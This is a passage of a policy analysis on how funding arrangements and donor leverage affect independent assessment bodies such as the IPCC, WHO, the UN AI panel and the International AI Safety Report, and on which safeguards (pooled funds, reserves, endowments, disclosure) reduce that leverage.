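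The IPCC survey comes closest to measuring this caution. Almost half of the respondents said they had faced a conflict between protecting a report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. One wrote that authors "might fear retaliation" from governments. Others said they judged comments on their merits. Only 19% of invited authors took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the survey can't show how common self-censorship is.

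### What drug studies show about company sponsors

The evidence that a payer can influence conclusions is much stronger in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence, published it.

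| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could not explain the difference by the usual faults in study design. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so a reader who checked only the methods could miss the bias.

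Assessment bodies write reviews, so studies of reviews are more relevant to them. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Authors with financial ties to the food industry reached favourable conclusions in 18 of their 22 reviews, while authors without such ties did so in four of nine. Competitors of the sweetener industry had funded the other four reviews by authors with ties, all of which were unfavourable.

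In five of the reviews, the results were unfavourable to the drinks but the conclusions were favourable. Authors with industry ties wrote all five, though the industry had not sponsored any of them. A list of donors would not have revealed these ties, because the money had gone to the authors in other ways. The sample is small, but an assessment could similarly have carefully written chapters and a summary that is more favourable to the funder than the chapters are.

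The effect appears less certain when a committee writes the text. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues found in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* that guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a drug or device when financial conflicts were present, and advisory committee reports were 1.20 times as likely. Both confidence intervals include 1, so neither result alone rules out the possibility of no effect. They conclude that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations across the types of document they studied, but warn that the documents may have differed in other ways.

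In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) are uncertain whether such conflicts are linked to the results of medical reviews, but they advise readers to be sceptical of the conclusions of reviews with conflicts.

These findings apply best to an AI company that pays for an assessment of its own models. They apply less well to a government that pays for a report with dozens of authors and outside reviewers, because the government sells no product and many people would have to accept a biased conclusion. A payer is still most likely to influence the summary, where a few people decide which findings to emphasise.

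Company money can also affect an assessment that accepts none of it. According to Oweke, industry funds much of AI research, which skews it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. If an honest panel reviewed 100 sponsored studies with the bias found in medicine, it would count 64 favourable results where independent studies might have produced 50. Unless the panel allowed for who funded the studies, it would report the industry's bias as the state of the evidence.

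### Donors compared with governments that approve the text

Tucker and colleagues argue that the IPCC's most serious independence problem is line-by-line approval by governments, not funding. The evidence largely supports them. In the 40-page draft that Crippa and Bayer studied, well over 1,000 government comments led to changes even before the final session, where governments negotiate the wording with the authors. *The Politics of Approval* describes this session as the last chance to shape the report. The summary that governments approve is also the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to use.

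Hai studied records of the sessions that approved six IPCC summaries between 2013 and 2022. For each of 574 statements, Hai noted which governments wanted changes and which defended the draft. Their positions closely followed their interests in climate negotiations. A country's voting record at the UN General Assembly, a rough measure of its support for a US-led world order, explained 48% of the variation, while its total emissions explained 13%.

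Hai did not test whether donations made a difference, but one example suggests countries did not need to donate to influence the text. The draft of the 2022 summary referred to phasing out fossil fuels. China asked for weaker wording, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted the phrase removed. The published summary does not mention a fossil fuel phase-out. All three countries have given the IPCC little or nothing.

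Large donors also use the approval process. The United States joined China and Saudi Arabia in weakening the message of the 2023 synthesis, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. It did so as a member government and would have had the same right to object without paying anything.

This comparison does not apply directly to AI, because the two AI bodies have no approval session. The main ways left to influence them are choosing their members, running their secretariats and paying for their work. Tucker and colleagues emphasise approval at the IPCC, but they also want changes to the UN panel's funding.

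Money can also affect approval at the IPCC. Only 86 of the 195 member countries appear at least twice in Hai's records as supporting or opposing a change. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the records sometimes name a few countries and add "and others". Hai thinks many governments seem moderate mainly because their delegations lack the capacity to intervene. The trust fund pays for many of these delegations to travel. If donations fall and fewer of these delegations can attend, governments that can afford their own tickets will have even more say over the final wording, whether or not they have ever given money to the IPCC.

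## Which safeguards reduce a payer's leverage?

Pooling donors' money and publishing what each donor gives costs little and makes it harder for a payer to withhold money from one piece of work it dislikes or to attach conditions in secret, but neither stops a payer from leaving. Protecting against a departure requires a reserve, an endowment or more donors, all of which small assessment bodies find hard to get. The World Health Organization (WHO) has been trying since 2022 to rely more on dues and less on donations, but when its largest payer left, it lost much of the progress it had made.

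### Pooled money

Pooling stops donors from defunding a single chapter, and it also lets a secretariat move money to where it is needed. Suppose two programmes need $50 million each, and donors earmark $70 million for the first and $20 million for the second. The organisation is only $10 million short overall, but the second programme is left $30 million short because the secretariat can't give it the first programme's surplus.

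In 2025 WHO was $210 million short of its approved budget, but it forecast an operational deficit of $581 million, mainly because donors had restricted most of the available money to particular purposes. WHO calls the programmes that lose out "pockets of poverty". The UN climate secretariat has a similar difficulty. UNFCCC's *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027* reports that UN auditors found the secretariat's growing dependence on supplementary funding, which comes on top of its core budget, causes operational problems.

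Whoever divides the pooled money gains some of the influence that donors lose. In the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, the three organisations that vote on spending have received half of the money.

Donors may also give less to a pool than to a project of their own. WHO's account for unrestricted gifts took in $237 million in 2023 and $277 million in 2024, according to WHO's list of contributions. That is only about a tenth of what donors give WHO in a year.

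### Multi-year pledges

A donor that has pledged money for several years can't threaten to withhold it each year. Pledges give more protection if they end in different years. If three donors give equal amounts on staggered three-year pledges, only a third of the income comes up for renewal in any year. In March 2026 the IPCC secretariat asked governments for multi-year pledges. France's 2018 pledge, which it paid in full, shows that they can work.

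Most parliaments vote on spending one year at a time, so a multi-year pledge holds only while a majority supports it. Suppose a government promises CHF 1 million a year for four years and pays the first instalment at once. If there is a 10% chance before each later instalment that a new budget cancels the rest, the recipient would get about CHF 3.4 million on average instead of the promised CHF 4 million, and there is a 27% chance that the last instalment never arrives.

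Germany shows how quickly a dependable donor can cut back. In May 2026 WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, appealed to Germany to restore its funding, which it had cut by half, according to People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists. Three months later the German government proposed further cuts to global health spending for 2027 (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Germany does not appear to have broken a written pledge. The same draft budget would slightly increase its dues to WHO, which suggests that a finance ministry under pressure cuts voluntary contributions first.

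WHO has tried to get longer commitments through an "investment round", an appeal for pledges covering 2025 to 2028. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* reports that donors promised another $210 million in May 2025, including $80 million from Switzerland and $57 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The foundation controls a large drug company, so some of this longer-term funding came from a donor with a commercial interest in health policy.

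A notice period is a weaker form of the same safeguard. When the United States joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave with a year's notice if it paid its dues in full for the current financial year, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025). It gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later without paying those dues. The notice still gave WHO a year to plan, whereas voluntary donors don't have to give any notice.

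### A ceiling on one donor's share

A ceiling keeps any donor from becoming indispensable. Its cost depends on what the other donors do. If the ceiling is a fraction c of total income and all other donors together give O, the most that the largest donor may give is

x = c × O / (1 − c)

A ceiling of 20% of total contributions would limit each payer to a quarter of what all the others give combined. In 2016 the IPCC's other donors gave about CHF 2.4 million, so the United States could have given only about CHF 0.6 million instead of CHF 1.96 million. Unless other donors had come forward, the IPCC's income would have fallen by about CHF 1.35 million, or 31%. This immediate cut would have been more than two-thirds of what the IPCC would have lost if the United States had stopped paying altogether, which is the risk the ceiling is meant to reduce. The Safety Report could not operate under any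 ceiling, because the UK is its only known cash payer and therefore provides all of its known cash funding.

The UN's 22% ceiling on dues doesn't have this effect, because the other members must pay whatever the largest payer is spared. But the ceiling failed to hold at WHO, which uses the UN scale with small adjustments. After the United States gave notice of withdrawal, WHO dropped the 22% American share without charging it to the remaining members, so it had to cut its budget. China's share on the scale is 20%, but it now owes almost 26% of the dues that WHO can expect to receive, which is above the ceiling.

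A less strict rule would let a body accept the whole gift but require it to put everything above the ceiling into a reserve. Day-to-day spending would be the same as under a strict ceiling, but the body could draw on the reserve if the donor stopped giving. At the 2016 level of American giving, the IPCC could have saved nearly CHF 5 million this way in three and a half years.

### A reserve

To cover the loss of its largest donor until others replace it, a body needs a reserve of

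R = s × B × T

where s is the largest donor's share of the annual budget B, and T is the number of years it takes to replace that donor. If the donor pays 30% of a budget of CHF 8 million and replacement takes two years, the reserve should be 0.30 × 8 × 2 = CHF 4.8 million.

If new money arrives evenly over the two years, half of this is enough. If two allied donors are likely to leave together, s has to include both. The IPCC would also need to keep this money separate from the CHF 5 million it wants for an orderly closure. Otherwise, it could survive a donor's departure only by spending the closure fund.

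The sums for the two AI bodies are small. The table assumes that a replacement takes one year. It uses the rough estimate of $875,000 for the UN panel and only the cash contract for the Safety Report, excluding the cost of the civil servants in its secretariat.

| Case | Largest donor's share | Annual budget | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, four equal donors | 25% | $875,000 | $219,000 |
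| UN panel, one donor giving 85% | 85% | $875,000 | $744,000 |
| Safety Report | 100% | £720,000 | £720,000 |

T is the hardest number to estimate. When the US first stopped paying into the IPCC's trust fund, in 2017, other governments replaced more than half of the missing money within a year. When it stopped again in 2025, they replaced none of it in the first year, so a reserve based on the 2017 experience would have been too small.

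Rearranging the formula gives the time an existing reserve would last. IPBES must hold a reserve of 10% of its average annual budget. If a donor that paid 30% of the budget left, the reserve would cover the gap for four months, which is too little time to find a replacement donor, given most government budget cycles.

The IPCC provides the best evidence that a reserve works, since its savings let it keep operating in 2025 without American money. But a large balance can make donors complacent. Some governments may have decided that year that the IPCC could wait for their contributions, though no one seems to have asked them whether they did.

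A reserve is also hard to refill in bad years. WHO's contingency fund for the first response to emergencies has a target of $100 million. Support for it fell by more than 30% in 2025, according to Think Global Health. By May 2026, with Ebola spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo, it held less than $20 million (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*). When a body relies on yearly gifts to fill its reserve, the gifts and the reserve often run short together, so it has to save in good years.

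A body must also be allowed to save money, and the UN's rules on unspent funds prevent the UN from doing so. According to the United Nations, one of its officials warned that these rules could cost it $600 million in 2027, perhaps a fifth of its budget, and called this "a race to bankruptcy".

### An endowment

An endowment is capital that a body invests to fund itself from the returns. Once a donor has permanently given the capital, it has nothing left to withhold. Endowments remove the threat of withdrawn funding more completely than any other safeguard, but they also cost the most.

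If an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, it must be 25 times the annual budget it covers. The UN panel would need about $22 million and the Safety Report £18 million, excluding its secretariat. The IPCC's full programme would need CHF 206 million, more than its trust fund has received from all donors since 1989.

None of the assessment bodies described here appears to have an endowment for its reports. The closest example is the IPCC's scholarship programme, which began with its Nobel Peace Prize money. The Crop Trust, which is not an assessment body, uses an endowment to help pay for seed banks, and it was still raising capital two decades after its founding in 2004.

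One rich donor could provide the $22 million endowment for the UN panel. But a gift of AI company shares would make the panel's income depend on the firms it assesses, so the panel would have to sell the shares at once. Even an ordinary stock market fund now has a good deal of its money in AI. Governments may also hesitate to endow a panel that the General Assembly could close or redesign after September 2027, unless the gift's terms specify who gets the capital back.

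An endowed body would be harder to discipline too. If its reports became poor or late, no government could respond by paying less.

### Publishing amounts and conditions

Disclosure helps limit hidden leverage. A donor that has to publish its conditions is less likely to ask for embarrassing ones, and readers can check whether a report favors the largest payer. Disclosure takes some staff time and may drive away a few donors who prefer privacy.

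WHO discloses its voluntary contributions thoroughly. Its *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2025* (2026) is a 33-page annex to its audited accounts, and the previous year's edition listed gifts in kind in a separate schedule. The UN panel could publish the same information about its four donors on one page.

WHO's experience also shows that disclosure does little on its own to reduce donors' leverage. Donors know that their names and amounts will be published, and they still earmark nearly everything. Tucker and colleagues accept this limit in their critique of the UN panel, writing that "transparency reveals influence; structural separation is what limits it."

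Another proposed safeguard is a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must stay out of a discussion. Without such a committee, a published list may reveal a problem that nobody is responsible for solving.

### Keeping fundraisers away from the drafts

Someone who will soon have to ask a government for money may be reluctant to annoy it in a draft. Separating fundraising from drafting is the only safeguard here aimed directly at that reluctance.

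The separation between fundraisers and drafters has to cover information as well as job titles. Fundraisers should not see drafts before other outsiders do, and drafters should not know which donor is about to renew. This is difficult in a secretariat of 14 or 21 people, and a separate fundraising office could cost as much as a smaller donor gives.

Donors also like to hear from the scientists, so Yoshua Bengio can probably raise money for the UN panel more easily than an official could. His appeal to the General Assembly was less risky than a private request would have been, because he addressed all member states at once and in public.

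The UN panel has partly separated drafting from fundraising, since its three drafting staff answer to the panel on substance. WHO has set up a separate foundation to help raise money, though there seems to be no study of whether this has made its technical staff less cautious. The case for separation is stronger at the UN panel because ODET, the office that coordinates its secretariat, needs its own donors. In 2025 ODET had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*.

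### WHO's move from gifts to dues

The largest recent attempt to reduce donors' leverage is under way at WHO. In 1950 gifts made up 20% of its budget. By 2017 they made up 80%, and most of that money was earmarked, Tedros said in a speech that People's Health Movement summarised. At one point more than 60% of WHO's money came from nine donors, according to the Center for Global Development.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, an independent panel on pandemic preparedness recommended that dues cover two-thirds of WHO's base budget, which excludes emergency appeals and polio, and that the rest be free of earmarks (summarised in WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2021). In 2022 member states agreed to a smaller increase, raising dues in steps from 16% of the budget in 2020 and 2021 to 50% of the base budget by 2030 and 2031. Björn Kümmel, the German official who chaired the negotiations, told Devex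 that member states ordered more from WHO than they wanted to pay for.

They have kept to the first part of the plan. Dues rose by 20% for 2024 and 2025 and by another 20% for 2026 and 2027 (WHO, 2025). The American departure more than cancelled the second increase, because the remaining members account for only 78% of the scale (1.20 × 0.78 ≈ 0.94). The dues WHO could bill fell by about 6%, from $574 million in 2025 to $537 million in 2026.

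WHO also cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. If every remaining member pays, dues will cover about 26% of the smaller budget. They would have covered 20% of the original one, so part of the apparent progress comes from WHO doing less. Some reports give a much higher share, such as Health Policy Watch's 40%, which doesn't fit the amounts WHO published.

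The result for 2024 and 2025 was worse. Think Global Health reports that dues came to 17% of the base budget, hardly more than before the reform began. Unpaid American dues probably explain much of the shortfall. WHO collected about 70% of what members owed for 2025, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of that year's arrears. Another 46 countries failed to pay in full within the year.

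Raising dues to 50% of the budget will now take steeper increases. Tedros has asked governments to approve three more, starting in May 2027 (WHO (2026)). Each would have to be about 25% for dues to cover half of a budget of today's size.

The increase in WHO dues will affect China most. Its dues rose from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026 because its share of the UN scale and the rate both went up. Before the 2025 vote, China asked WHO to "avoid rushing into any decisions", Health Policy Watch reported. China now pays more in dues than any other country, but its voluntary contributions were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). If China opposes the next increase, WHO will have replaced one powerful payer with another.

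Gifts to WHO have become less flexible, despite attempts to make them more so. Donors tied 91% of voluntary contributions to specific purposes in 2025, a larger share than before, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*. Only 8% of the gifts that supported WHO's programme budget were fully flexible or restricted only to a theme. The European Union told WHO's member states in May 2026 that the balance between flexible and earmarked money was "also a responsibility of Member States" (EEAS's *WHA79*), and the EU's own members are among the states that could change it.

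WHO had lost 9.4% of its staff by the end of 2025 and expected to lose nearly a quarter by the middle of 2026. Tedros said in February that things would have been "far worse" without the higher dues, and that WHO had raised about 85% of its core budget for 2026 and 2027 (Mishra, 2026, *Global health systems ‘at risk’ as funding cuts bite, warns WHO*). He has an interest in defending the reform, but the figures support his claim. The second increase brings in about $90 million a year from countries that might otherwise have given nothing extra. It was too small to replace the American share of the dues, which would have been about $150 million in 2026, let alone the American gifts.

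### Proposals for AI assessments

Tucker and colleagues would accept either pooled contributions for the UN panel or ring-fenced ones, which may go only to the panel. The Digital Cooperation Fund pools gifts but doesn't ring-fence them. A panel account within the fund, open to any donor but with no earmarking for single reports, would do both. The fund would have to relax its rule against gifts for a single project.

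The firewall that Tucker and colleagues propose between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat could mean moving the drafters, reviewers' comments and timetable to an institution that raises no money for the panel. The United Nations University already employs the three drafting staff, so it could also take over the comments and timetable, though it should then give up its vote on the fund's spending. Tucker and colleagues point out that member states and the UN Secretariat would have to make these changes, because the panel can't make them alone.

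Before the General Assembly had settled on an AI panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed one in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Their paper contains little about money, but it suggests a council of 40 member states, elected for three years and modelled partly on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve the budget or make recommendations on it. If the council decided budgets by the two-thirds majority they propose, at least 14 members would have to object to block one, whereas a single government can block a budget at the IPCC.

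The weakness is that the council voting on the budget would also approve the experts and could change the report's wording, also by a two-thirds majority. A government could then offer its budget vote in return for softer wording. The Assembly created no such council, which avoided that risk but left the panel with no one to approve a budget.

Morse and colleagues also wanted each working group to have a vice-chair from an organisation with "institutional resources", such as the International Telecommunication Union or, for the group on AI risks, the UK's AI Security Institute. This would provide experienced staff cheaply, but it would also tie each subject to one host, much as an earmarked gift does. The UK institute would help to organise both the UN's work on risk and the Safety Report.

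The Global Solutions Initiative focuses on vetting. It wants clear, consistent criteria for outside money that supports the panel, and safeguards in any new AI fund to stop wealthy sponsors from using donations to gain political influence or privileged market access. It doesn't specify the criteria, so the UN would still have to decide difficult cases, such as a foundation with shares in an AI company.

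### Why governments resist

Governments pay more readily for work they can put their name to. A minister can more easily show a parliament a meeting in Madrid or a technical unit in Japan than a 4% share of a common budget. Japan has given the IPCC almost seven times as much for the inventory unit it hosts as for the shared trust fund. If the IPCC had accepted only pooled money, it might have received less from Japan, and the unit's work would probably have suffered.

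WHO has appealed for years for less earmarking without reducing it, which suggests that donors strongly prefer to earmark. Researchers who studied WHO's dependence on the Gates Foundation nevertheless blame member states for not providing sustainable funding, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. Both explanations can be right, because a foundation with a cause will fund that cause, and it has more influence when governments leave the rest of the budget unfunded.

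One compromise is to give donors credit but no control. A government could host a meeting whose agenda the experts had already set, or pay to translate a finished report. IPBES similarly allows extra gifts only for activities its members have approved.

Another objection is that leverage can be useful. A donor that threatens to leave because a secretariat wastes money serves its taxpayers, and multi-year pledges, reserves and endowments all weaken that threat. A review of the body's management halfway through a pledge, with all donors present and the results public, would keep most of the pressure to avoid waste. It would also make it harder for a donor to disguise a complaint about a finding as one about costs.

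A panel that costs less than $1 million a year can also afford only a limited number of safeguards, because a conflict committee, a separate fundraising office and a new account all need paid staff.

### What the two AI bodies have now

As of early December 2026, neither body had most of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled money | No, one cash payer | Partly, through a fund that also serves other projects |
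| Multi-year pledges | None known | None known |
| Ceiling on one donor's share | None | None |
| Reserve | None known | None of its own |
| Endowment | None known | None known |
| Amounts and conditions public | Contract values yes, secretariat costs no | Donors' names only |
| Fundraising kept apart from drafting | No fundraising staff listed | Drafters answer to the panel, but fundraisers work in the same secretariat |

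The Safety Report discloses more about its cash, largely because UK procurement law requires it. At the end of 2025, the trust fund behind the UN panel held more than enough to fund the reserves calculated above, but its committee has not publicly set any of that balance aside for the panel.
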